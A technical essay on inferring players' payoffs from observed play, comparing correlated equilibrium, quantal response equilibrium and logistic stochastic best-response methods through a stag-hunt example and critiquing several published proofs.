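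Even if strong rationality is meant as caution, it discards information that the observer has. Waugh and colleagues describe players as, at worst, "indifferent between our predictive distribution and their true behavior", but they define indifference by regret. The hunters have no regret in either both-Stag or the maximum-entropy equilibrium, yet they earn 4 in the first and 3 in the second. Under strong rationality, an observer who knows the payoffs would make the same prediction, giving both-Stag a probability of 0.433, whether they had watched a pair hunt stag for years or hunt hare.

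In their 2013 extended version, the three researchers acknowledge that strong rationality treats players as indifferent among correlated equilibria. When the demonstrations show a preference, the researchers add constraints that make the prediction match the demonstrated features on average. Suppose the only feature is the hunter's payoff. Both-Stag demonstrators earn 4, and no other behaviour earns both hunters that much, so the constrained model predicts both-Stag. Both-Hare demonstrators earn 3, which is also the average in the maximum-entropy equilibrium, so the constraint doesn't change the prediction. The model can recover both-Hare play only if the observer counts stags and hares separately.

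### Correlated equilibrium without the entropy rule

Other researchers assume correlated equilibrium but leave the choice among equilibria to the data. In *An inverse correlated equilibrium framework for utility learning in multiplayer, noncooperative settings*, Bestick, Ratliff and colleagues (2013) use nearly the same name for a different method. It needs only a linear program to compute all the utility parameters under which the observed play is a correlated equilibrium, and it doesn't predict behaviour. They tried it on a simulated game of Chicken and on a trial of a mobile fitness game, in which five players weighed their privacy against a reward for burning calories.

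For the hunters, a program of this kind reduces to two bounds. If hunters told to hunt stag find their partner there with frequency $p$, obedience implies $h \le 4p$. If hunters told to hunt hare would have found their partner at the stag with frequency $q$, obedience implies $h \ge 4q$. In data from the maximum-entropy equilibrium for $h=3$, $p = 0.75$ and $q \approx 0.34$, so an observer who makes no assumption about equilibrium selection learns that $h$ is between 1.36 and 3. The true value equals the upper bound because the constraint on Stag binds.

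Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2016), in *Inverse Game Theory*, study how hard such programs are to solve when there are many players. Writing out such a game in full is impractical, but many games have a compact description. On a road network, for example, a driver's delay on each road depends only on how many others use it. Given the structure of such a game and a compact description of the observed correlated equilibrium, their polynomial-time algorithm finds utilities that explain the equilibrium. The result holds for several families of games, including congestion, scheduling and network design games.

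The problem becomes NP-hard if the observer must also infer the structure, such as which players affect one another. Kuleshov and Schrijvers prove this by translating a logic problem called 3-SAT into games. 3-SAT asks whether true-or-false variables can be set so that every clause in a list holds, where a clause holds if at least one of its three conditions does. Each variable becomes a player with the actions True and False, and each clause becomes a game in which one of three players has a hidden link to an extra player. Choosing the link amounts to choosing which condition makes the clause hold. The proof requires a linked player to strictly prefer one action, so if the observer links the same player in one game where it plays True and another where it plays False, no utilities can explain both choices. Finding a consistent set of links and utilities therefore solves the 3-SAT problem.

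Kuleshov and Schrijvers mention entropy as an optional way to choose among the utilities that fit the observed behaviour. Maximizing it spreads a player's valuations evenly over the possible outcomes and does not change the observed behaviour. *Inverse Game Theory: An Incenter-Based Approach* (2025) also selects among utilities, choosing a central point of the consistent set because it is the most robust to the observed equilibrium behaviour. Neither rule affects which equilibrium the players are assumed to have reached.

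Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko (2026), in *Inverse Learning in 2 × 2 Games*, estimate the equilibrium together with the utilities. Every correlated equilibrium of a two-by-two coordination game is a mixture of five extreme ones. For the hunters these are both-Stag, both-Hare, the mixed Nash equilibrium and two equilibria in which only one of the hunters ever waits alone. The method finds the mixture and the utilities that make the data most probable. If both hunters played Stag every day, it would put all the weight on both-Stag, and every $h$ between 0 and 4 would fit perfectly. Estimating the equilibrium from the data avoids the bias of a wrong selection rule, but without such a rule nothing narrows the range of $h$ here.

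Aguirre Salazar and colleagues tested their method in a simulated game of Chicken, where the average error of the estimated weights fell from 0.133 with 500 observations to 0.084 with 2,000. The error for their version of Bestick and colleagues' method fell only from 0.133 to 0.126. In a traffic game with 2,000 observations, the errors were 0.017 for their own method and 0.111 for the other. They drew the demonstrations in both tests from the maximum-entropy correlated equilibrium. This guarantees that the data are consistent with the solution concept, but the errors might be larger for drivers with a settled convention, whose behaviour can reveal less about their utilities.

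### Players without a mediator

Kuleshov and Schrijvers point out that correlated equilibria arise naturally when players learn from repeated play. This result from learning theory is the usual answer to doubts about whether correlated equilibrium can describe players without a mediator or traffic light, such as two hunters in a forest or drivers at an unmarked junction.

A hunter's regret is the average gain the hunter would have made over the season by hunting hare on all the days spent waiting for the stag, or the reverse. Certain learning rules guarantee that this regret shrinks towards zero, however the partner behaves. If both hunters use such a rule, the record of their joint play comes to satisfy the inequalities for a correlated equilibrium, up to a shrinking error. Their shared history takes the place of the mediator, and neither hunter needs to know the other's payoffs. The rules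 must control the regret for every switch from one action to another. Weaker rules, which compare a player's results only with those of always playing one fixed action, guarantee less in general, although the guarantees are the same when each player has only two actions.

This theorem justifies using correlated equilibrium as the solution concept, but not choosing the one with the highest entropy. Under the theorem, the record of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria, which includes both-Stag and both-Hare. Which of these the hunters approach depends on how they started and on early luck. The theorem gives no reason to expect them to approach the highest-entropy equilibrium.

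Correlated equilibrium may not describe players who have neither a signal nor time to learn. Aguirre Salazar and colleagues simulated drivers at a junction with and without a device that privately recommended actions. When drivers had the device and obeyed it, their method predicted 86.4% of decisions correctly, compared with 41.8% for their version of Bestick and colleagues' method. They report that both methods fitted poorly without the device, but give no accuracy figures. Their method then put all its weight on the mixed Nash equilibrium, in which drivers randomize independently. A model of drivers who respond noisily to one another's last actions predicted 72.6% of decisions without the device.

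## Entropy regularization and the claim of a unique equilibrium

Players without a mediator choose independently, and they may make mistakes. In *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) assume that players choose with some random error, with probabilities that depend on the actions' relative payoffs, and that they expect everyone else to do the same. A quantal response equilibrium (QRE) is a fixed point of this process. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that one always exists and fitted the model to various experimental data.

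Freihaut and Ramponi hope that noise in the demonstrators' choices will show how much better one action is than another and also leave the game with only one equilibrium. The first idea is largely right, but the stag hunt can have more than one equilibrium even with noise.

### From action probabilities to payoffs

The logit form of QRE follows from adding a reward for randomness. Let $u_i(a)$ be agent $i$'s expected payoff from action $a$, averaged over the other agents' play. The agent chooses its action probabilities to maximize

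$$\sum_a \pi_i(a)\,u_i(a) \;-\; \tau \sum_a \pi_i(a)\ln \pi_i(a),$$

where the second term is the entropy of the agent's own choice multiplied by the temperature $\tau = 1/\lambda$. At the maximum, the agent cannot gain by moving a little probability from one action to another. That requires $u_i(a) - \tau\ln\pi_i(a)$ to have the same value, $V_i$, for every action, so

$$\pi_i(a) = e^{\lambda\,(u_i(a) - V_i)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad u_i(a) = \tau\ln\pi_i(a) + V_i.$$

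The first equation is the logit rule. The second rearranges it and is all an observer needs for inference. An agent's log action probabilities, multiplied by the temperature, equal the average payoffs of its actions up to a constant.

For a hunter who plays Stag with probability $p$ beside a partner who plays it with probability $q$, subtracting the equation for Hare from the equation for Stag gives

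$$h = 4q - \tau\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

In a Markov game, the agent also cares about where its action leads. Write $a$ for the first agent's action and $b$ for the second's. The same steps then give, for every state and every action of the first agent,

$$\sum_b \pi_2(b\mid s)\,R_1(s,a,b) = \tau\ln\pi_1(a\mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\sum_b \pi_2(b\mid s)\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a,b)\,V(s').$$

(Freihaut and Ramponi write $\lambda$ for the temperature.)

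### What noisy demonstrators reveal in a Markov game

Freihaut and Ramponi prove that a reward is feasible for QRE demonstrators exactly when it satisfies this equation for some function $V$. Each agent has one equation for each state and own action, but one unknown payoff for each state and joint action. If two agents have ten actions each, an agent has 100 unknown payoffs in every state and only ten equations, which also contain the unknown $V(s)$, so 91 degrees of freedom remain per state. An observer therefore gets exact averages from noisy play, rather than the inequalities that a pure Nash equilibrium gives, but cannot separate the payoffs in each average.

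Their error bound shows what happens when the observer has to estimate the policies and the transitions. For each truly feasible reward there is an estimated one nearby, and the distance between them grows with the error in the agent's log probabilities, the error in the transitions and the error in the opponent's policy. All three errors are divided by the true and the estimated probability of the opponent's action $b$, so payoffs against rare actions are the hardest to pin down. The proof overlooks that a wrong estimate of the opponent's policy also distorts the transitions the agent expects. Correcting this adds another term to the bound but does not change the order of the sample complexity, which is

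$$\frac{\gamma^2 R_{\max}^2\,|S|\,|A|\,|B|}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\varepsilon^2\,\Delta^4}$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here $|A|$ and $|B|$ are the numbers of actions and $\Delta$ is the smallest probability that either demonstrator gives to any action. The bound for pure Nash demonstrators has no $\Delta$. The appendix suggests a small regularization parameter as a way to keep $\Delta$ large, but under the paper's own definitions a small parameter makes agents nearly deterministic and $\Delta$ tiny.

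Freihaut and Ramponi also ask when the reward itself can be identified. With the opponent's policy fixed, single-agent results apply to the average reward on the left of the equation. The observer can recover it up to a constant after seeing the agent respond to two opponents who change the dynamics in sufficiently different ways. However, the theorem assumes that the average reward is the same against both opponents. That is plausible for a driver who cares only about arriving, if other drivers can only cause delays. The assumption fails for a hunter, because the average reward for Stag is $4q$, which changes with the partner.

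To recover the full reward, they assume it is linearly separable, $R_1(s,a,b) = R_A(s,a) + R_B(s,b)$, and claim that two environments identify it up to a constant. Suppose first that the opponent plays the same policy in both. The $R_B$ term then cancels, and the observer learns how the agent ranks its own actions. But the observer can't determine $R_B$, because the agent would behave the same if $R_B$ included an extra term that averages zero under the opponent's policy.

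If the opponent's policy differs between the environments, the paper requires a certain matrix to have a high rank. The main text states a rank larger than the matrix can have, and the smaller rank in the appendix is also unattainable. Even if the two policies differ in every state, one can add amounts to $R_B$ that average to one constant under the first policy and to another constant under the second. Adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't change anyone's behaviour, so the data cannot rule these additions out. In any state where the policies agree, the data leave $R_B$ undetermined, as before.

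Separable rewards also leave out much of what makes games interesting, because in a one-shot game an agent with such a reward has the same preference between its actions whatever the others do. The hunters' payoffs are not separable, since a hunter gets 1 more from Stag than from Hare if the partner plays Stag, but 3 less if the partner plays Hare.

Freihaut and Ramponi repeat their test on the matching game, this time with demonstrators who play a QRE. They report that the recovered rewards created no new pure equilibria and correlated much better with the true rewards than those recovered from Nash play. They conclude that QRE demonstrations prevent new pure equilibria in simple games.

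That conclusion is too strong. At $\lambda = 1$, the one-shot matching game has a QRE in which the first player chooses $a_1$ with probability 0.56 and the second with probability 0.44. The first player's average advantage from $a_1$ is therefore about 0.22. Under the true payoffs, $a_1$ is better by 3 against $a_1$ and worse by 2 against $a_2$, which gives this average. Payoffs that make $a_1$ worse by 1 against $a_1$ and better by 1.2 against $a_2$ fit equally well. With corresponding payoffs for the second player, both mismatched action pairs become equilibria. If the experiment never produced such rewards, the reason must be how the algorithm chose among feasible rewards.

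### Does regularization leave one equilibrium?

The argument for uniqueness relies on the fact that, at any positive temperature, an agent has exactly one best policy against given opponents, because the entropy term rules out ties. This guarantees a unique solution when there is only one agent. With several agents, each agent's best policy depends on the others' policies, and there can be more than one combination in which every policy is the best reply to the others.

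The hunters show this. A hunter is more inclined to play Stag the more often the partner does, so in any QRE both must play it with the same probability $p$. With $h = 3$, this probability must satisfy

$$p = \sigma\big(\lambda(4p-3)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

To count the solutions, solve for the precision instead:

$$\lambda = \frac{\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)}{4p-3}.$$

As $p$ falls from 1/2 to 0, the right-hand side rises steadily from 0 to infinity, so every $\lambda$ has exactly one solution in this range. Between 1/2 and 3/4 the right-hand side is negative, so there are no solutions. As $p$ rises from 3/4 to 1, it falls from infinity to a minimum of about 3.59 at $p \approx 0.92$, then rises back to infinity. The game therefore has one QRE when $\lambda$ is below about 3.59 and three when $\lambda$ is above it.

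| Precision $\lambda$ | Probability of Stag in each QRE |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 0.0000003, 0.83 and 0.99 |
| 10 | almost 0, 0.78 and 0.99995 |

As $\lambda$ grows, the three QREs approach the three Nash equilibria. One-shot games are a special case of Markov games, so this is a counterexample to the general claim.

The matching game in Freihaut and Ramponi's own experiment is another example. Its one-shot form has three QREs once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.81. At $\lambda = 1$, one is the QRE above, and in the other two the players choose $a_1$ with probabilities 0.88 and 0.80, or 0.20 and 0.12. Counting later rewards for matching makes coordination more valuable, which lowers the threshold to about 0.17 if $\gamma = 0.9$. The experiment computes a QRE by updating one player's strategy against the other's until neither changes, so the result can depend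 on the starting strategies. The paper does not give the experiment's temperature.

For uniqueness, Freihaut and Ramponi cite *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove, 2021). The paper's theorem covers weighted zero-sum polymatrix games, which are one-shot games on a network. Each player uses a single strategy against all its neighbours, and the players' payoffs, multiplied by fixed positive weights, always add up to zero. If every player has a positive temperature, such a game has exactly one QRE, and a smooth form of Q-learning converges to it exponentially fast, even if the game has infinitely many Nash equilibria. For arbitrary one-shot games, Leonardos and colleagues prove only that a QRE exists and takes the logit form. The uniqueness theorem doesn't cover the stag hunt, because both hunters prefer both-Stag to both-Hare, so no positive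 weights can make their payoffs add up to zero in both outcomes.

The algebra in their proof shows where the competition matters. Suppose that $\pi$ and $\pi'$ are both QREs at temperature $\tau$, and let $u_i(\pi_{-i})$ list agent $i$'s expected payoffs for its actions. The logit formula implies

$$\sum_i (\pi_i-\pi_i')\cdot\big[u_i(\pi_{-i})-u_i(\pi'_{-i})\big] = \tau\sum_i\big[D(\pi_i\Vert\pi_i')+D(\pi_i'\Vert\pi_i)\big],$$

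where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are that is zero only if they are the same. The left side measures whether agents reinforce one another's changes. In a two-player zero-sum game it is always zero, which forces the two QREs to be identical. The same holds if it is never positive, a property that game theorists call monotonicity. Weaker structural conditions can also be enough, at least for Nash equilibria. *A variational inequality framework for network games* (2017) obtains a unique one in some network games that are not strongly monotone.

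For the hunters, the left side is $8(p-p')^2$, because each hunter's move towards Stag makes Stag more attractive to the other. The right side is at least $8\tau(p-p')^2$. The QRE is therefore unique if $\tau > 1$, whatever the value of $h$. This is the high-temperature condition, under which there is enough noise to outweigh the reinforcement between the hunters. At $h = 2$ the threshold is exact, since two more QREs appear as soon as $\lambda$ exceeds 1.

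Uniqueness can also depend on the payoffs of a particular game. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* examines a game with three actions per player. In any QRE of this game where better actions are more likely, players choose each action a third of the time. The 2016 proof uses the game's payoffs and does not rely on noise alone.

Coordination games had already shown that the number of QREs can change. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, study potential games, in which one function records every player's gain from changing its own action. For two hunters who play Stag equally often, that function plus the entropy terms is

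$$p^2 + 3(1-p)^2 + 2\tau H(p),$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of one hunter's choice. At $\lambda = 5$ it has peaks near both-Hare and both-Stag, with a valley at 0.83. Raising the temperature moves the valley towards the both-Stag peak until they meet and disappear.

A temporary increase in exploration can have lasting effects. Suppose the hunters are near both-Stag at $\lambda = 5$ and then experiment more for a while, so that $\lambda$ falls to 3. The equilibrium they were in no longer exists, and they drift to hares. When $\lambda$ returns to 5, they are on the hare side of the valley and keep hunting hares. Leonardos and Piliouras prove that in some potential games such an increase can cut every agent's eventual payoff by an arbitrarily large factor, and that in others it can raise it by as much.

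McKelvey and Palfrey did show that, in almost every game, the logit QRE selects a unique Nash equilibrium as the error goes to zero. The usual construction starts at $\lambda = 0$, where everyone chooses at random, and follows the QRE continuously as $\lambda$ rises. For the hunters, this path runs from $p = 1/2$ down to both-Hare, the risk-dominant equilibrium. Following the path is a selection rule, and the path does not lead to both-Stag.

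### Inference without a unique equilibrium

The inversion formula does not need uniqueness. Suppose the observer knows that $\lambda = 5$ and has unlimited data on one pair of hunters. The formula then gives:

| Equilibrium the pair plays | $4p$ | $\tau\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ | Inferred $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near both-Hare | 0.00 | −3.00 | 3 |
| Middle | 3.32 | 0.32 | 3 |
| Near both-Stag | 3.97 | 0.97 | 3 |

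This is Fu and colleagues' conditional inversion, with noisy replies instead of exact ones. Freihaut and Ramponi's feasible set and error bound do not need a unique equilibrium either. Their accuracy criterion is worded as if the estimated game had only one equilibrium, but every QRE of a game is close to being an equilibrium of any game with nearly the same rewards and transitions.

Having several equilibria can even help the observer infer the payoffs. In the one-shot game, a single pair gives the observer only one equation about how a hunter compares Stag with Hare. Suppose the observer knows none of the payoffs but watches one pair near both-Stag and another near both-Hare, and assumes that all the hunters have the same rewards. The observer can then use two equations to work out that Stag's payoff is 1 higher than Hare's when the partner plays Stag and 3 lower when the partner plays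 Hare. If the game had only one QRE, all pairs in equilibrium at the same temperature would give the same equation.

With finite data, $h$ can be estimated more accurately near both-Stag than near both-Hare. Near both-Stag, a hunter takes a hare about once in 128 days, and 1,000 days of observation give an estimate of $h$ with a standard error of about 0.07. Near both-Hare, a hunter goes after the stag about once in 3.3 million days. An observer who never sees this happen would estimate its probability as zero, and the formula would then give an infinite value for $h$.

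Forward solving does require choosing an equilibrium. A solver that follows the path from $\lambda = 0$ leads to the same error as the earlier solver that returned the risk-dominant equilibrium. With data from hunters near both-Stag, the most probable $h$ is just below 2, although at that value the solver predicts far fewer hares than the hunters take. A solver can also search from many starting points. The program *gambit nfg logitdyn* tries 100 random ones by default and looks for QREs that are stable when players repeatedly adjust their noisy replies. For the hunters, it could find the two outer equilibria but not the middle one, and the observer would still have to choose between those two.

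Applying the reward to a new game involves the same choice, unless that game has only one QRE. If the hunters' precision fell to 3, for instance, there would be a single QRE, and an observer who had inferred $h = 3$ could confidently predict that they would hunt hares, whichever equilibrium they had played before.

### Choosing a temperature

An observer could try to restore uniqueness by assuming a high temperature, but guaranteeing that every candidate value of $h$ has only one QRE requires $\lambda \le 1$. At $\lambda = 1$, a hunter who is certain that the partner will play Stag still takes hares 27% of the time, which is implausibly often for an expert whose behaviour is worth learning from.

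If the demonstrators are more precise than that, the assumption distorts the inference. Hunters who play Stag on 99.2% of days would seem to dislike hares, with $h \approx -0.9$, because only a large payoff gap could make players who are assumed to be so noisy choose so consistently. But a realistic low temperature brings back the other equilibria and makes the informative mistakes rare. Near both-Stag at $\lambda = 5$, the factor $1/\Delta^4$ in the sample bound is about 270 million.

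Usually the observer does not know the temperature. If the payoffs are also unknown, the observer can infer only the ratio of rewards to temperature, because doubling both leaves all choices unchanged. Experimenters avoid this problem because they set the payoffs themselves and can estimate $\lambda$ from the choices. In the hunters' case, the known payoffs of 4 and 0 fix the scale, but a single pair still gives only one equation for two unknowns.

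| Assumed $\lambda$ | $h$ inferred near both-Stag | $h$ inferred near both-Hare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.9 | 15 |
| 2.5 | 2.0 | 6 |
| 5 (true) | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

The errors go in opposite directions because overestimating the noise exaggerates whatever preference the hunters show. The two estimates agree only at $\lambda = 5$, so an observer who sees one pair of each kind, and assumes that they share the same $h$ and $\lambda$, can recover both values.

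All of this also depends on the noise following the logit formula. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) prove in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that, without further assumptions about the errors, a QRE can explain any distribution of behaviour in any normal-form game. The shape of the noise matters most for rare actions. If the observer replaces the logit errors with normally distributed ones of the same standard deviation, the estimate from the pair near both-Stag rises only from 3 to 3.1, but the estimate from the pair near both-Hare falls to 1.8.

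## Logistic stochastic best-response equilibrium

A game can have several QREs because each agent replies to the other agents' policies, and the replies can reinforce one another. Yu and colleagues keep the logit formula but let each agent reply to the actions the others have taken. The result, the logistic stochastic best-response equilibrium (LSBRE), is a unique distribution over joint actions, however precise the agents are.

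### Taking turns

In a one-shot game, the construction starts from any joint action. The agents then take turns. On its turn, agent $i$ observes the others' current actions $a_{-i}$ and draws a new action of its own with probability

$$P_i(a_i \mid a_{-i}) = \frac{\exp\big(\lambda R_i(a_i,a_{-i})\big)}{\sum_{a_i'}\exp\big(\lambda R_i(a_i',a_{-i})\big)}.$$

The other agents keep their actions until their own turns. Every action has some chance of being drawn, so the process can move from any joint action to any other, and its starting point eventually stops mattering. Such a process, called an ergodic Markov chain, has exactly one stationary distribution. This distribution is the LSBRE, and it gives the long-run frequency of each joint action. Yu and colleagues treat every demonstrated joint action as an independent draw from it, so the turns only define the distribution.

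With $h = 3$ and $\lambda = 1$, a hunter whose partner is at the stag joins in with probability 0.73, and a hunter whose partner is taking hares goes after the stag with probability 0.05. In the long run, the probabilities of both-Stag, each mismatch and both-Hare are in the proportions

$$e^{\lambda(4-2h)} \;:\; e^{-\lambda h} \;:\; 1.$$

The table compares the LSBRE with the QRE of the same game. It also includes a variant that Aguirre Salazar and colleagues use, in which both hunters reconsider at the same time, each replying to the other's previous action.

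| $h = 3$, $\lambda = 1$ | Both-Stag | Each mismatch | Both-Hare |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSBRE (hunters take turns) | 0.110 | 0.040 | 0.810 |
| Simultaneous replies | 0.022 | 0.127 | 0.723 |
| QRE | 0.004 | 0.056 | 0.885 |

In the QRE, each hunter knows only that the partner hunts stag 6% of the time, so hunting stag is worth about 0.24 on average. The hunters choose independently, so they almost never both hunt stag. In the LSBRE, a hunter who finds the partner hunting stag usually does the same, so both hunt stag about 30 times as often as in the QRE.

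If the hunters reply simultaneously, each still chooses Stag 15% of the time overall, as in the LSBRE, but their choices are no longer correlated. My choice today depends on your choice yesterday, which depends on mine the day before. Your choice today depends on mine yesterday, so our two choices on any one day belong to separate chains of replies. With two players, this variant always produces independent play in the long run.

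Aguirre Salazar and colleagues point out that computing a QRE is as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium. Computing a stationary distribution only requires solving a system of linear equations, although the system has one unknown for every joint action.

### Uniqueness as a selection rule

The odds of both-Stag against both-Hare are $e^{\lambda(4-2h)}$ to 1. If $h$ is above 2, both-Stag becomes rarer as the precision $\lambda$ grows. With $h = 3$, its probability is 0.11 at $\lambda = 1$, about 0.018 at $\lambda = 2$ and 0.00005 at $\lambda = 5$. If $h$ is below 2, both-Hare becomes rarer instead. The LSBRE therefore concentrates on the risk-dominant equilibrium as $\lambda$ grows, so guaranteeing a unique LSBRE amounts to a rule for selecting that equilibrium.

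The process spends nearly all its time at both-Hare, even though each hunter earns less there, because hunters leave both-Stag far more often than they leave both-Hare. A hunter who switches to hare at both-Stag loses only 1. At $\lambda = 5$ this happens about once in 150 turns, and the partner then almost certainly switches to hare too. A hunter who switches to stag at both-Hare loses 3, and this happens only about once in 3.3 million turns.

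The long run can take a very long time to arrive, though. At $\lambda = 10$, hunters who start at both-Stag make their first mistake after about 22,000 turns on average, or 60 years at one turn a day. Such a pair could hunt stag together all their lives, even though the LSBRE gives both-Stag a probability of about two in a billion. Bergerson counts LSBRE among the solution concepts that are more flexible than Nash equilibrium. It allows mistakes, but it cannot represent a lasting convention that is not risk-dominant.

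### When the order of turns matters

The hunters' proportions are the same whether they alternate or draw lots for each turn, because their reply probabilities are compatible. This means that one joint distribution has both hunters' reply probabilities as its conditional probabilities. The turn-taking process is then a Gibbs sampler, a standard method for drawing from a joint distribution by redrawing one variable at a time.

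Yu and colleagues give shared rewards as an example of compatibility, but it is enough for the game to be a potential game. With two players and two actions each, the replies are compatible if a switch by either player multiplies the other's odds by the same factor. A partner's switch from Hare to Stag multiplies each hunter's odds of choosing Stag by $e^{4\lambda}$, so the hunters' replies are compatible. They would still be compatible if the hunters valued hares differently, but not if one hunter were more precise than the other.

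Compatibility fails when the players' interests are opposed. Suppose a seeker and a hider each choose one of two places. The seeker gets 1 if they choose the same place, and the hider gets 1 if they don't. With precision $\lambda = 1$, whoever has just moved gets the reward with probability 0.73. If the seeker moves last in each round, the seeker finds the hider 73% of the time. If the hider moves last, the figure is 27%, and if each turn goes to a player drawn at random with equal probability, it is 50%. The same rewards and precision give three different equilibria, each unique for its order of turns.

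Yu and colleagues fix the order in which agents move in one-shot games, but their notation for Markov games could also mean a random order. When the agents' replies are incompatible, they call the process a pseudo-Gibbs sampler and cite work showing that it behaves well if the conditional probabilities are estimated from a large enough dataset. Such probabilities are nearly compatible because they describe the same joint distribution. In hide-and-seek, the agents' conditional probabilities come from opposed rewards, so more data would not make them compatible.

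### Working backwards through a Markov game

A Markov game needs more than one such process because today's actions affect tomorrow's state. Yu and colleagues assume a fixed number of steps $T$ and start from the last, where only the immediate reward matters. In each state, they run the turn-taking process to get a joint policy $\pi^T(a\mid s)$. They then move back one step at a time, each time replacing the immediate reward with

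$$Q_i^t(s,a) = R_i(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[H\big(\pi_i^{t+1}(\cdot\mid s')\big) + \mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi^{t+1}}\,Q_i^{t+1}(s',a')\Big],$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the agent's own next choice. The LSBRE of the whole game is the resulting sequence of $T$ joint policies.

For example, suppose the hunters have two days, but go home early if they catch the stag on the first. At $\lambda = 1$, the second day is worth about 3.41 to each of them, of which 2.99 is average catch and 0.42 is entropy. Both-Stag on the first day gives each hunter a total of 4, while a hunter who takes hares that day can expect 6.41 over the two days. The probability of both-Stag on the first day therefore falls to about 0.004, from 0.11 in the one-day game.

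### Fitting rewards with the pseudolikelihood

Yu and colleagues assume that the expert policies form a unique LSBRE under unknown rewards. Ideally, they would choose the rewards that make the demonstrated joint actions most probable, but the stationary distribution has no closed form in general. They replace the joint probability with the product of each agent's probability given the others' actions. The logarithm of this product, summed over the demonstrations, is the pseudolikelihood:

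$$\sum_{m}\sum_i \log P_i\big(a_i^m \mid a_{-i}^m;\,\omega_i\big),$$

where $m$ counts demonstrations and $\omega_i$ are the parameters of agent $i$'s reward. Each term needs only the reply formula, so nobody has to compute an equilibrium.

Their theorem states that, with enough data, maximizing the pseudolikelihood gives the same parameters as maximizing the joint likelihood. It requires the demonstrations to be independent draws from the LSBRE of some rewards. The proof also needs compatibility, which is not among the theorem's stated conditions, because it treats the conditional probabilities of the stationary distribution as the agents' actual replies. These can differ in games like hide-and-seek. If the seeker always moves last, the two players are in the same place 73% of the time, so someone fitting the hider's replies would conclude that the hider likes being found. With random turns,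 both players would seem indifferent to whether the hider is found.

The sampling condition matters even for the hunters, whose replies are compatible. Suppose a pair plays the QRE near both-Stag at $\lambda = 5$, with each hunter independently taking hares about one day in 128. The observer wrongly assumes an LSBRE, knows $\lambda$ and has unlimited data. The table shows the estimates when the observer knows every payoff except one.

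| Unknown payoff | True value | Joint likelihood | Pseudolikelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hare | 3 | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| A share of the stag | 4 | 6.83 | 3.97 |

When the value of a share of the stag is unknown, the joint likelihood and the pseudolikelihood differ because only the joint likelihood uses the selection rule. Under LSBRE, a pair is usually at both-Stag only if both-Stag is risk-dominant, which would require a share worth more than 6. The pseudolikelihood takes the partner's behaviour as given, as conditional inversion does. It depends on how often a hunter joins a partner who is at the stag, and hunters do so frequently whenever a share is worth clearly more than a hare.

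When the value of hares, $h$, is the unknown, both methods give the same estimate, because both choose the $h$ at which LSBRE hunters would go after the stag as often as this pair does. The pseudolikelihood goes wrong here because of the rare days when the partner takes hares. The hunter doesn't know this in advance and usually waits at the stag alone. A hunter responding to the partner's actual choice would almost never wait there alone if hares were worth 3, so those days lower the estimate, which would otherwise be 3.03. For a pair with the same true payoffs that nearly always takes hares, both methods give about 3.5, so the observer would wrongly conclude that the two pairs value hares differently.

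### The adversarial algorithm

In a large Markov game, even the conditional probabilities are hard to compute, because each one contains a sum over everything that might happen later. Yu and colleagues estimate that sum by sampling, in an algorithm called multi-agent adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (MA-AIRL). Each agent has a policy $q_i(a_i\mid s)$, the sampler, and a classifier, the discriminator, which estimates the probability that an action came from the expert:

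$$D_i(s,a) = \frac{\exp f_i(s,a)}{\exp f_i(s,a) + q_i(a_i\mid s)}.$$

Training alternates between the two. The researchers run the samplers, adjust each $f_i$ so that the discriminator separates expert behaviour from sampled behaviour more accurately, and then train each sampler to maximize the average of

$$\log D_i - \log(1-D_i) = f_i(s,a) - \log q_i(a_i\mid s).$$

Training therefore pushes the sampler to balance a high learned reward $f_i$ against keeping its actions random. If training succeeds, the sampler approximates the expert's policy and $f_i$ approximates the expert's advantage function, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average.

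An advantage function mixes the reward with the value of future states. To separate them, Yu and colleagues adopt a decomposition from single-agent work:

$$f_i(s,a,s') = g_i(s,a) + \gamma\,\phi_i(s') - \phi_i(s).$$

The last two terms are potential-based shaping, so $\phi_i$ can absorb future value and leave $g_i$ closer to the true reward. With one agent, $g_i$ recovers the true reward up to a constant under suitable conditions, but Yu and colleagues do not prove this for games.

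The practical algorithm departs from the theory because each sampler $q_i$ depends only on the state, whereas an agent's action in an LSBRE depends on the others' actions. The samplers therefore act independently and cannot reproduce correlated play. Each one maximizes its expected $f_i$ plus its own entropy, so if training converges in a one-shot game, the samplers are in a QRE of the learned rewards. With the hunters' true payoffs and $\lambda = 1$, both samplers would hunt stag on 0.4% of days, compared with 11% in the LSBRE.

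At higher precision, the samplers can also end in different QREs depending on where they start. Yu and colleagues first train the samplers to copy the demonstrations directly, to reduce the exploration needed later. In a game like the stag hunt, this training would also start them near the demonstrators' equilibrium, whether or not LSBRE favours it.

The printed algorithm also simplifies the rewards by giving each discriminator only the states and its own agent's action as input. In a one-shot stag hunt, a reward of this form could not make hunting stag worth more when the other player does the same.

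### MA-GAIL and the comparison of 2019

Yu and colleagues compared MA-AIRL with MA-GAIL, the adversarial imitation method of Song and colleagues. In the theory behind MA-GAIL, Song and colleagues take the Nash equilibria with the greatest entropy for given rewards. To solve the inverse problem, they look for rewards under which each expert does well compared with any policy it could switch to while the others keep theirs.

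Their main theorem describes the policies obtained by re-solving the game under the inferred rewards. It assumes that each such game has only one maximum-entropy Nash equilibrium, which they explain in a footnote is necessary because the set of Nash equilibria can have gaps. The hunting game with $h = 3$ satisfies this assumption, but its maximum-entropy equilibrium is the fragile mixed one, because the two pure equilibria have zero entropy. So even with the true rewards, the theory would not predict the behaviour of two hunters who always play Stag.

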